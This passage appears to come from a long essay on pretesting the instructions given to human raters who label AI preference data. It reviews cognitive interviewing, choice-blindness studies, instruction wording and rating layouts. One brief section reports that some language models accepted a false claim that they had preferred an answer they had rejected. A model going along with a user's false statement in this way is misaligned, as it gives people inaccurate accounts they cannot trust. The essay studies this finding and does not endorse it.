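|---|---|
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | About a third |
| 20 | About half |
| 50 | About 80% |

Small samples were more likely to reveal the problems that three experts had judged most damaging, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of these had less than a 50% chance of being found. The experts' ratings of damage agreed only weakly, though (their average correlation was 0.23). Some of the 210 problems, such as those that appeared in only one of the 90 interviews, may also have been coders' mistakes, in which case it doesn't matter that a small sample would miss them.

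The study probably understates how well small pretests would work on a rating task. Its interviews averaged 34 minutes for 60 questions, or about 34 seconds per question, and most of the interviewers had little experience with the method. An interviewer who spends an hour on "helpful" and "harmful" can probe much further.

### Twenty raters with most of the data

Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's most prolific workers, roughly 20 people, produced about 80% of the data, so twenty interviews could have covered nearly all of this group.

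Interviewing everyone in a group guarantees that anyone who holds a reading is interviewed, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether the interview reveals it, which depends on s. If four of the 20 held a reading and s was 0.5, the chance that at least one of them would reveal it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, compared with 88% for 20 people drawn from a large pool in which the same share held it. If only one person held it, the chance would be 50%. That person would still have supplied about 4% of all the data on average, far more than one respondent contributes to a national survey.

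Anthropic could not have interviewed the 20 prolific raters before collecting any data, because it learned who they were only once their work was coming in. It could have run a small pretest first and interviewed the 20 once it had identified them. The company was already spot-checking their conversations and corresponding with them by email and Slack, so the interviews would have taken little extra effort. Raters who have spent an hour discussing "helpful" may judge differently afterwards. That would be good if they had learned the intended meaning, but a problem if they had only picked up the interviewer's worries.

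### Whether different interviewers find the same problems

Some evidence suggests that pretests find real problems. Blair and Conrad cite three studies in which problems found in small pretests and left uncorrected turned up again in later survey interviews. In one of these, Willis and Susan Schechter used cognitive interviews to predict how the answers to five questions would change in field tests once the wording was revised. Their predictions held for four questions and partly for the fifth.

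But interviewers and analysts often disagree about what they heard. Conrad and Blair had eight interviewers conduct five interviews each, using a 49-question questionnaire. Four were experienced and used their usual methods. The other four had less experience and were allowed to probe only when a respondent showed some sign of difficulty, such as a long silence. Four coders then listened to all 40 recordings.

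Agreement between interviewers and coders on whether an answer revealed a problem was low, with a kappa of 0.31 overall, 0.24 for the experienced interviewers and 0.38 for those whose probing was restricted. The experienced group reported one and a half times as many problems, but 36% of their probes asked about the meaning of terms that the respondent had shown no sign of misunderstanding. The two groups also differed in training and experience, so the restriction on probing may not explain the whole difference.

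The number of problems also depended heavily on how many coders had to agree. There were 0.42 problems per question if one coder was enough, 0.09 if at least two had to agree, and 0.004 if all four did. A developer who acted on every problem that any coder noticed would rewrite much that was fine, but requiring unanimity would leave almost everything unchanged. The rule proposed above, with two coders and two raters, is a compromise.

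A 2009 study by Conrad and Blair, which Conrad summarizes in *Cognitive Interviewing*, gives more reason for confidence. Agreement about individual answers was again poor, and interviewers who probed beyond what people had said tended to see problems that most judges did not. Yet across all the interviews, the judges agreed fairly well on which questions most needed repair. A rating task has only one or two questions, so a developer could use this kind of agreement to decide whether "helpful" or "harmful" needs work more urgently. Claims about what one particular rater meant would be less reliable.

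Different organizations also get different results. Presser and colleagues describe an experiment by Theresa DeMaio and Ashley Landreth in which three organizations tested the same questionnaire, each using two interviewers who conducted five interviews apiece. The problems they diagnosed overlapped only modestly. The organization that found the fewest problems was the only one that relied on notes and memory instead of reviewing the tapes. However, when a fourth organization tested the three revised questionnaires, none was consistently better or worse. Either several repairs can work equally well, or the final test was not sensitive enough to tell them apart.

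Other methods also find different problems from those found in interviews. Conrad and Blair cite a 1994 comparison by Stanley Presser and Blair, which found that cognitive interviews mainly reveal comprehension problems, the kind a developer studying reinterpretation wants to find. Presser and colleagues report another comparison, in which the possible problems that experts identified in a questionnaire were very different from the actual problems found by analyzing recorded interviews. A developer could first have a colleague look for ambiguities in the instructions, then build the prepared pairs around them.

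### A labeling task that was tested first

People who design labeling tasks sometimes pretest them. Shvartzshnaider, Apthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations*, wanted crowdworkers to highlight the parts of privacy policies that state who sends information, who receives it, what kind it is and under what conditions it moves. Before the main collection, they tried the task on UserBob, a service whose users narrate what they are doing as they do it. They collected seven sessions, each under 15 minutes, and adjusted the instructions where people had been confused. They describe this as a form of cognitive interviewing.

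In the main collection, 99 workers passed a screening test and labeled 48 excerpts. Their labels were usually right, with an average precision of 0.9 against an expert's annotations. But the majority vote correctly identified 89% of the information types and only 43% of the senders. The researchers did not run the original instructions for comparison, so their results don't show how much the seven sessions helped. If s is 0.5, the formula gives seven sessions a 52% chance of exposing a misreading that a fifth of workers share. A narrated session without an interviewer may well have a lower s, since nobody asks the worker what they took "sender" to mean.

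This task was easier to pretest than a preference comparison because the researchers had defined each label and had an expert's answers to check against.

### Written probes and simulated raters

*Web probing* puts the follow-up questions into an online form, so hundreds of people can answer them. Some will leave the box empty or write only a few words, and nobody can ask them to explain. But a large sample can make up for a low s. If 5% of raters hold a reading and a written probe exposes it one time in five (s = 0.2), there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 raters will reveal it. With ten interviews and s at 0.5, the chance is 22%.

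NVIDIA and Meta collected similar written justifications from their raters. These are useful because they show why one answer won, but a rater can write "more helpful" without revealing what they meant by "helpful." A small change to the form would help, such as asking on every fiftieth comparison what the losing answer would have needed to win.

Researchers have also begun to simulate pretests with language models. Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, had one copy of GPT-4o interview others playing invented respondents. Another copy then read the transcripts and suggested changes. They first tried this on a questionnaire about technology at work that the German institute GESIS had pretested with people in 2016. The simulation flagged 5 of the 13 questions, but that count doesn't show how many of the human pretest's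 findings it reproduced.

They then used it on a questionnaire about political trust and asked 238 people in the United States to rate the original and revised versions. People found the simulated pretest's wording more specific, but they found the original, which a language model had also written, clearer. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that the models were better at writing questions than at pretesting them. For example, the simulation flagged the statement that Congress acts in citizens' best interests as too general, and suggested that Congress "consistently prioritizes citizens' best interests over political agendas". The new version adds a second claim, so someone who disagrees with it could be rejecting either part.

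Newer models than GPT-4o may do better, but developers trained them partly on earlier raters' choices, so a simulated rater may repeat the reading of "helpful" that the pretest is meant to check. It would be safer to have a language model ask the questions and people answer them. Adhikari and colleagues cite research in which language model interviewers collected data of about the same quality as traditional methods. If that holds for cognitive interviews, a developer could afford to interview 100 raters instead of ten.

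## What raters can and cannot say about their own choices

An interview can reveal only what a rater can say or happens to show during the session. If a rater prefers longer answers without knowing it, an interview has almost no chance of revealing that preference, and a hundred interviews will do hardly better than ten. How often raters are unaware of such preferences depends on how well people know the causes of their own choices, which psychologists have debated since the 1970s.

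### Reasons that sound right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

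Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by thinking of a sensible reason for it, not by remembering how they made it. Their explanation is right when the sensible reason happens to be the real one. For example, someone explaining why they preferred a pair of stockings might mention a finer knit but not the pair's position on the table, because position doesn't seem like a sensible reason.

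Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant's intelligence and flexibility, how much they liked her, and how sympathetic they thought she would be, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Their reports matched the true effects closely for intelligence (a correlation of 0.94), where people share clear ideas about what should count, but hardly or not at all for the other three (−0.31 to 0.14). People who had not seen the file guessed how such details would affect them, and gave nearly the same answers as the readers. Each correlation covers just five details, so the exact values mean little, but the readers seem to have had no better information than the guessers.

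Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also don't show that people could never report such influences.

A rater swayed by an answer's length will probably say they preferred it because it was "more detailed", since raters don't consider "longer" a respectable reason. A rater who valued the detail will probably give the same explanation.

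### Defending an answer they did not choose

The stocking survey shows that the shoppers as a group gave wrong reasons, but it doesn't show which shoppers were wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) identified errors by individuals. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of 354 such trials. In the rest, they usually explained the choice as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some cited features found only in the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. The researchers call this *choice blindness*, and *How something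 can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with model answers. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data. After four of the choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the person did not object.

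In one case, the user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed the answer the rater had not chosen, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

The figure of 91% probably overstates how many raters were fooled. Two language models coded the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had chosen; criticizing it did not count. Some justifications fitted the original answer instead of the displayed one, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Many may also have had only weak preferences, since participants agreed with the original labels just 56% of the time.

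Wu also argues that the preference labels themselves are unstable. The experiment is weaker evidence for this, because the swap came after the rater had chosen and nobody asked the rater to choose again. In ordinary data collection, the recorded choice would have been the rater's own. The experiment calls into question the justification written next to that choice.

Other researchers dispute that people fail to notice the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Once the researchers had explained the trick, participants picked out more than four-fifths of the swaps they hadn't reported, with few false alarms. They may have identified some of these by looking at the pairs again, but their pupils had also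 widened during the unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised.

People detect changes to their answers at widely different rates across experiments. The table includes *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, which altered identification decisions. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, which altered ratings on a sympathy scale, people detected 40.5% of the changes.

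| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Reported at the time | Reported then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Chosen face | 13% | 26% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | Identification decision | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Chosen photograph | 56% | 92% |

Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than the earlier studies suggested, but that doesn't make people's explanations more trustworthy in an interview. Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. A cooperative rater may similarly invent a reason because the interviewer seems to expect one. Interviewers can reduce this risk by telling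 raters at the start that "I don't know" is a useful answer.

Replacing the raters with language models would not avoid the problem. Wu also told 15 models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when the model's first reply contained a choice without any reasoning, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

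### Reports of current thoughts

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked for information that people never had. In Ericsson and Simon's account, people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory, and can still report much of it shortly afterwards. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer and are often wrong.

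The stocking survey fits this account because shoppers who never thought about position had no memory of it to report. In other studies, researchers compared groups under different conditions and asked participants why they behaved as they did. Ericsson and Simon point out that people can't remember why they acted differently from another group, because they never made that comparison. People also can't remember how they would have reacted to conditions they didn't experience.

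In some studies, people reported their thoughts accurately. In one card-sorting experiment, people stated the rule they were following before they placed each card, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. In another, people gave reasons for their placements, and the reasons fitted the placements in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These tasks suited self-report unusually well because people were deliberately trying out rules that they could state in a few words. A rater who asks "Which of these could the user act on?" is doing something similar, unlike a rater who simply finds one answer better.

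Nisbett and Wilson agree with Ericsson and Simon on much of what matters for a pretest, although *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their dispute as typical of the polarized views on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, how they evaluate things and what they intend. Ericsson and Simon accept that an influence people never notice will not appear in their thoughts. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a record of someone's thoughts is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. If ten raters think aloud and none mentions length, length may still have affected all ten.

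### Meanings are easier to report than causes

Raters can usually say what a word means to them, but they can much less reliably say why they chose one answer over another. A rater can check whether they think "harmful" covers insults by thinking of an insult and deciding whether it counts. But to say whether an answer's friendly opening changed their choice, they would need to know what they would have chosen without it.

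A reason that a rater invents can still be useful evidence of what they think "helpful" means. Suppose a rater picks an answer because of its length, doesn't realize it, and explains that it "covers everything". This explanation of the choice is wrong or incomplete. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right, the rater found it by asking what would make an answer more helpful, so it shows that they consider coverage helpful. A pretest is therefore better at finding reinterpretations than at finding the surface cues that influence raters.

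| Question to the rater | Where the answer comes from | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| What are you thinking? (during the choice) | Current thoughts | What the rater notices |
| Would the wrong time for a bus count as harmful? | A fresh judgment | Where the rater draws the line |
| What made this answer more helpful? | Some memory, plus ideas about good answers | Which reasons the rater accepts |
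| Did the length influence you? | Mostly inference | Little about the cause |
| Would you have picked it if it were shorter? | A guess about a choice never made | Little, so show the shorter answer instead |

Raters may also not always find it easy to say what they mean by "helpful" or "harmless." Those who have read the instructions may repeat the official definition while applying another. Nisbett and Wilson note that clinicians and stockbrokers can state with some accuracy how they weigh evidence, but suspect they are recalling rules from their training. To check for this, a developer could give the instructions to people who have not judged any answers and ask what reasons they expect raters to give. If they list the same reasons as the raters, the developer may have learned from interviewing the raters what people commonly think makes a good answer, but little about why the raters made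 these particular choices.

Experience makes it harder for raters to explain their choices. Ericsson and Simon found that people report less about steps that have become automatic through repetition. The 20 or so people who produced most of Anthropic's data may have had the steadiest interpretations of "helpful" and the least to say about them while choosing. Asking them to judge invented borderline cases would work better than asking them to think aloud, because an unfamiliar case makes them think again about what the word means.

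### Written reasons next to the choice

Some developers, including NVIDIA and Meta, ask raters to explain their choices in writing. Because raters write their reasons after choosing, the reasons will almost always fit the choices, as they did in Wu's experiment even when raters were explaining choices they had not made. A better test of a rater's reasons would be whether those given for some pairs predict the rater's choices on others. For example, a rater who keeps writing "more accurate" should also prefer a short correct answer to a long one with a mistake in it.

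Most datasets don't include raters' reasons, so there are none to test. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain that writing out one's reasoning takes far more time and money than giving a label, and that good explanations are hard to encourage with pay. They instead have a language model reason about an item several times, and they keep a line of reasoning that ends in the human's rating. Training on this reasoning made AI judges agree with people more often. But many lines of reasoning can lead to the same rating, so a developer can't use the model's reasoning to learn what the original rater meant by "complex" or "helpful".

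Some of the inconsistent ratings discussed earlier come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Before showing them any answers, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries how important it was that a model be factual, fluent, creative, safe and so on. Most then talked with the models. They scored up to four opening answers to each prompt and rated how well the best one had done on each quality and how important that quality had been to their choice.

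The two ratings people gave after the conversation correlated strongly with each other, except for safety. Both correlated only weakly with what people had said in the survey, so someone who had called factuality essential was not much more likely to cite it as the reason for a choice.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the link between people's general values and the reasons they gave for their choices. A person who values factual answers has little reason to mention facts after asking for a poem. Nearly everyone also rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as very important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100, and such similar ratings can't predict much about how people differ. Both the values and the reasons are self-reported, so the correlations between them don't establish whether either one predicts which answer a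 person will choose.

The strong correlation between the later ratings does little to show that raters know why they chose an answer. A person who has just rated an answer as well written will find good writing a plausible reason for having chosen it, whether or not it was the real reason. *PRISM* is also poorly suited to detecting unreported effects of length, because the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

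### What raters read before choosing

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded raters' behavior as well as their reasons. Their dataset, *PreferRead*, contains 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, each judged by three of 300 people. The text was blurred except where the rater pointed the mouse, so the researchers could record what each person read, for how long and in what order. They counted a return to the prompt or an answer as re-reading if the rater had moved on to another part and then spent at least a second there.

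Raters re-read some of the text in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the prompt in 26% and the rejected answer in 25%. They also skipped more words toward the end of an answer, especially a rejected one. de Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognize the weaker answer early and then check the one they favor. A rater who sincerely says "I compared them both" may therefore have read the rejected answer less thoroughly.

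Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with one another (p = 0.001). Raters who disagreed switched between the two answers more often (p = 0.002), read slightly more slowly and took longer paths through the text. The proportion of words read had no detectable relationship with agreement. A single return to an answer may be a careful check and repeated switching may be a sign of indecision, but difficult pairs could also cause both the switching and the disagreement. Raters had to reveal the text with a mouse, which is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, so the exact rates may not apply to a normal rating page.

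After each choice, the raters ticked a reason: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. The link between these reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The list limited what raters could report. "More helpful" only repeats the question, and a rater could tick "more concise" but had no option for "more detailed". An interviewer could make better use of such recordings by playing one back and asking, for instance, what the rater was looking for when they returned to the second answer. The rater would have paid attention to this, so Ericsson and Simon would expect them to remember it for a short time.

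### Finding cues that nobody mentions

A developer can find influences that raters don't notice by changing the answers or the instructions and seeing how the raters' choices change. Contrast pairs are a way to change the answers. Suppose a developer interviews ten raters about a task that includes a question on removing coffee from a wool sweater. All ten explain their choices by clarity or accuracy, and nobody mentions length. The developer then writes 20 pairs of answers to similar questions. Both answers in a pair give the same advice, but one is longer because it also restates the question and repeats the main point of the advice at the end. Two hundred new raters judge one pair each, and 120 choose the longer answer.

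If length made no difference, about 100 would have chosen it. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the percentage, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 60% rate is 10 points above 50%, or about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, in about one of every 200 such tests. The true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. The test therefore detected a cue, length, that ten interviews missed, but it can't show why the raters favored it.

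The developer has to show the longer answer on the left and the right equally often, because a preference for one side of the screen, as with the stockings, could otherwise be mistaken for a preference for length. (The raters in *PreferRead* showed no preference for either side.) The judgments also need to be independent. If 20 raters judged ten pairs each, and any two choices by the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 4.9 points, and the same result would be only two standard errors from 50%.

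Repeated judgments from each rater can also show how an overall rate of 60% for choosing the longer answer arose. Every rater may lean slightly toward length, or a fifth of them may always pick the longer answer while the rest choose at random (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%). A rater who picks the longer answer 60% of the time has less than a 1% chance of picking it ten times out of ten. If several of 20 raters did so, the second explanation would be more likely, and the developer would know which raters to interview.

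The developer can also split the wording of the instructions, randomly assigning raters to one of two versions. For example, one version might say "Choose the more helpful answer", and the other might add "Extra length does not make an answer more helpful". Both groups judge the same pairs. Raters can't report the effect of the added sentence because each sees only one version, but the developer can measure it by comparing the groups. If only the first group favors longer answers, many raters probably misunderstood what the developer wanted. If both groups favor them equally, length may influence raters in a way that an instruction can't easily correct, or the second group may have ignored the added sentence.

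Comparing two groups takes more data than testing whether one group differs from 50%. If 60% of 200 raters choose the longer answer under the first wording and 50% of another 200 do so under the second, the difference has a standard error of 4.9 points and is barely significant. Nearly 400 judgments per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

Developers can also analyze pilot choices without writing special pairs. They can measure how the two answers in each pair differ in length, tone or agreement with the user, then run a regression like the one Sharma and colleagues used to study sycophancy. This method uses realistic answers and can cover many features at once, but it can separate length from quality only if someone has measured quality well. It also can't test a feature that nobody thought to include. Interviews can suggest such features. For example,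 if a rater says that an answer "felt lazy", the developer can look for what gave that impression.

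## Whether clearer instructions change what raters reward

If a pretest shows that several raters take "helpful" to mean thorough, the developer can rewrite the instruction, but this is worthwhile only if raters then choose differently. Survey researchers have better evidence than AI developers on whether clearer wording changes people's answers, because many survey questions have right answers.

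### Explaining a term during the interview

In 1997, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad first compared interviewers who could explain a term with interviewers who had to leave its meaning to the respondent. Explanations raised accuracy on complicated cases, those near the edge of a definition, from 28% to 87%. For example, one question asked whether someone had bought household furniture. A receipt for an end table made this a simple case, but a receipt for a floor lamp made it complicated because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't count lamps as furniture.

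Conrad and Schober's *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* reports that respondents were almost always right about the simple cases with either kind of interviewer. A follow-up added three intermediate methods, such as reading out the official definition only on request, and their accuracy on the complicated cases was between that of the two original methods. Free explanation raises overall accuracy by about 59 points times the share of cases that are complicated, which is 6 points when one case in ten is complicated and 30 when half are. Interviews with free explanation also took more than three times as long.

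Rewording a survey question in advance is a weaker remedy for misunderstanding than explaining it during the interview. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, argue that respondents have to match a question's words to their own circumstances, and that no single wording can make this match for everyone. In one of their interviews, a woman said that five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college. The interviewer let her decide whether to count the sister, and she stayed with five. When another interviewer later told her not to count people who were away at school, she changed her answer to four. Conrad and Schober conclude that pretesting and rewording alone can't easily remove such misunderstandings.

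Respondents in that study asked for 4% of the explanations they received, and interviewers volunteered the rest. Raters who have to ask for help may therefore gain much less than respondents did in the 1997 experiment.

Judging whether a response is "helpful" is also more like answering an opinion question than a question about furniture. In *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) asked 490 people the same five factual and five opinion questions twice. The second time, half of them had an interviewer who could explain terms such as "good times financially". The explanations led more people to change their answers, and the effect was about the same for both kinds of question. Opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so the changes show that the explanations had an effect but not that the new answers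 were better.

A developer could automate the explanations. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* reports 50.9% accuracy on complicated cases with virtual interviewers that were good at clarifying terms, compared with 25.9% with less capable ones. A similar assistant on a rating page could ask a rater who keeps choosing the longer answer what "helpful" means to them, and then correct their interpretation.

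### Same definitions, different screens

The layout of a labeling task can change the labels even if the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 raters judge whether 3,000 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. All the raters read the same tutorial, and the researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts. Three raters judged each tweet in each layout. The researchers then trained BERT models, an older and smaller type of language model, on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five.

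| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet: hateful, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hateful | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
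| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

(Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.)

The share of tweets labeled hateful varied by 6.7 points and the share labeled offensive by 7.4, while model accuracy varied by no more than 3 points. Raters used both labels least when the questions shared a screen. They may have treated the labels as alternatives, although they were allowed to tick both. If so, the layout changed what the words meant to them. But they may also have ticked fewer boxes because it was less work. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch when raters went through all their tweets twice.

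These shifts would probably matter less in a preference comparison. If a layout makes raters more likely to call any text offensive, it affects how they judge both answers in a pair and may not change which one they choose.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested a format change on Anthropic's 2022 data. They took 720 pairs of answers, half from the helpful and half from the harmless data, and had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge them twice. In one round, the raters scored each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose the better one or neither. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the raters to judge "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined, so the experiment can't show whether a definition would have helped.

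The format made little difference to how much raters agreed with one another. Kappa was 0.40 when they compared the answers directly and 0.38 when the researchers inferred preferences from the separate scores. But raters disagreed about different pairs in the two formats, and only about a quarter of the most disputed items were the same in both. Individual raters gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, although outright reversals were uncommon (12%) and most mismatches involved a tie.

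Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. This is possible, but nobody judged the pairs twice in the same format, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. With only two raters per pair, chance also strongly affects which pairs look disputed.

Changing who did the rating made a larger difference. The researchers derived preferences from small language models by comparing the probability each model gave to each answer. Most pairings of models agreed strongly (a weighted kappa above 0.8), but the models matched people's choices only moderately. The answer pairs the models disagreed about were also almost entirely different from those people disagreed about. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current AI judges.

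### Specific rules instead of "harmless"

One way to redesign a broad criterion is to break it into rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did this for Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and asked raters about each one separately.

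The researchers compared specific harm rules with a single general rule against harmful statements. Raters held 1,078 conversations with an earlier chatbot, trying to make it break either one specific rule or the general one. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on much the same scale as kappa, was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47–0.59 and 0.29–0.46, don't overlap.

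This is some of the best evidence that raters apply "harmful" differently from one another and that more specific wording can increase their agreement. But asking several questions also gives raters several chances to notice the same bad statement, which could raise agreement without changing what anyone means by harm, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Raters could also agree on a rule that misses what the developer cares about.

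The rules also changed what raters looked for. Raters trying to break the general rule seldom got the chatbot to offer financial advice, even though the instructions listed this as an example of harm. Raters assigned a specific rule against financial advice succeeded much more often. A developer who wants data on a neglected kind of harm may therefore do better to assign raters a rule about it than to add it to a list of examples.

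Glaese and colleagues also trained two classifiers to detect whether a conversation had broken any rule. One received the text of a rule along with the conversation, and the other learned only a general verdict. The classifier that received the rule text ranked a rule-breaking conversation above an acceptable one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Both classifiers learned from the same raters' answers about specific rules, so the advantage comes from how the classifier used the labels and doesn't show that the labels were better.

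OpenAI also used narrow rules to address its vague safety instructions, but it had a language model apply them instead of human raters. That may improve the reward, but it can't show how raters would respond to the same rules.

### Separate questions about help and harm

When a criterion combines several qualities, raters also have to decide how much each should count. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) removed this decision from the rating task in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full plan ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

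For comparison, the researchers also collected a single overall preference for answers from the first round of the project. Raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates are about 23%, 38% and 33% of the way from chance to full agreement. Raters' agreement with the researchers was at least 90% on the separate questions and below 80% on the single one. Agreement with the researchers comes closer to testing whether raters applied the intended meaning, but the 90% partly reflects a rule that the researchers would reject any batch with lower agreement.

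Separating the questions gave "helpful" an unusual meaning, since few people would call a good plan for murder helpful. Early talks with the rating team showed that raters might struggle with the distinction. Dai and colleagues wrote two guides with explanations and examples, compared about 200 candidates' answers with their own and kept 70 of the candidates, and held frequent meetings, sometimes daily, to settle questions. The result therefore shows what separate questions can achieve when raters are carefully selected and trained. A developer who only adds a line to the rating page may not get the same result.

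The safety labels also address a problem in Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a reward model couldn't learn that both answers in a pair were harmful. Dai and colleagues trained a *cost model*, which gives more harmful answers higher scores, to minimize

−ln sigmoid(c_worse − c_better) − ln sigmoid(s_worse × c_worse) − ln sigmoid(s_better × c_better)

Here c is an answer's cost score, "worse" means more harmful, and s is 1 if raters marked the answer unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. The other two terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If both answers are unsafe, the first term is the same for scores of 1 and 0.5 as for scores of −1 and −1.5, but the other terms add 0.79 to the loss in the first case and 3.01 in the second. The model therefore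 learns to give even the less harmful answer a positive score, which indicates harm.

A language model trained on the single preference became noticeably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with the separate questions. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports a similar advantage for separate preferences. But both projects changed the training method along with the questions, so the better models don't prove that raters understood "harmless" any better.

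### Several scores instead of one verdict

A developer can also score several attributes and decide later how to combine them. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a large dataset of this type, scored by a language model instead of people. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), GPT-4 scored four answers to each of nearly 64,000 prompts for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A common version of the dataset keeps only two answers per prompt, with the highest-scoring answer overall marked as chosen and a random one of the other three marked as rejected.

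Suppose the overall score is the sum of four ratings. Answer A gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness and 4 for honesty, and answer B gets 3, 4, 5 and 4. A wins by 17 to 16, but a record of only the winner doesn't show that B was more truthful or that the result was close. A developer who has kept the individual scores can give truthfulness more weight and reverse the choice without collecting new ratings.

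*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis, rescored 500 of the chosen and rejected pairs with three other automatic scorers. Two general reward models gave the chosen answer the higher score in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third, which scored safety, did so in only 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than half (p = 0.033). The paper concludes that the single label reflects a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, so it isn't a neutral measure of quality.

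The result is good evidence that the chosen response isn't necessarily the safer one, but weaker evidence that collapsing the scores caused this. Safety was not one of the four attributes, so a developer could not recover it from the original scores. Since GPT-4 did the scoring, the study also doesn't show whether people would interpret "helpful" differently if they had four scales.

Separate scores may be less useful when people do the rating. Hosking and colleagues' raters let one bad impression affect unrelated scores. The lawyers' rubric scores matched the intended order less well than their simple choices did, although length may have helped the choices match. A developer who adds scales can therefore end up with fewer independent judgments than scores.

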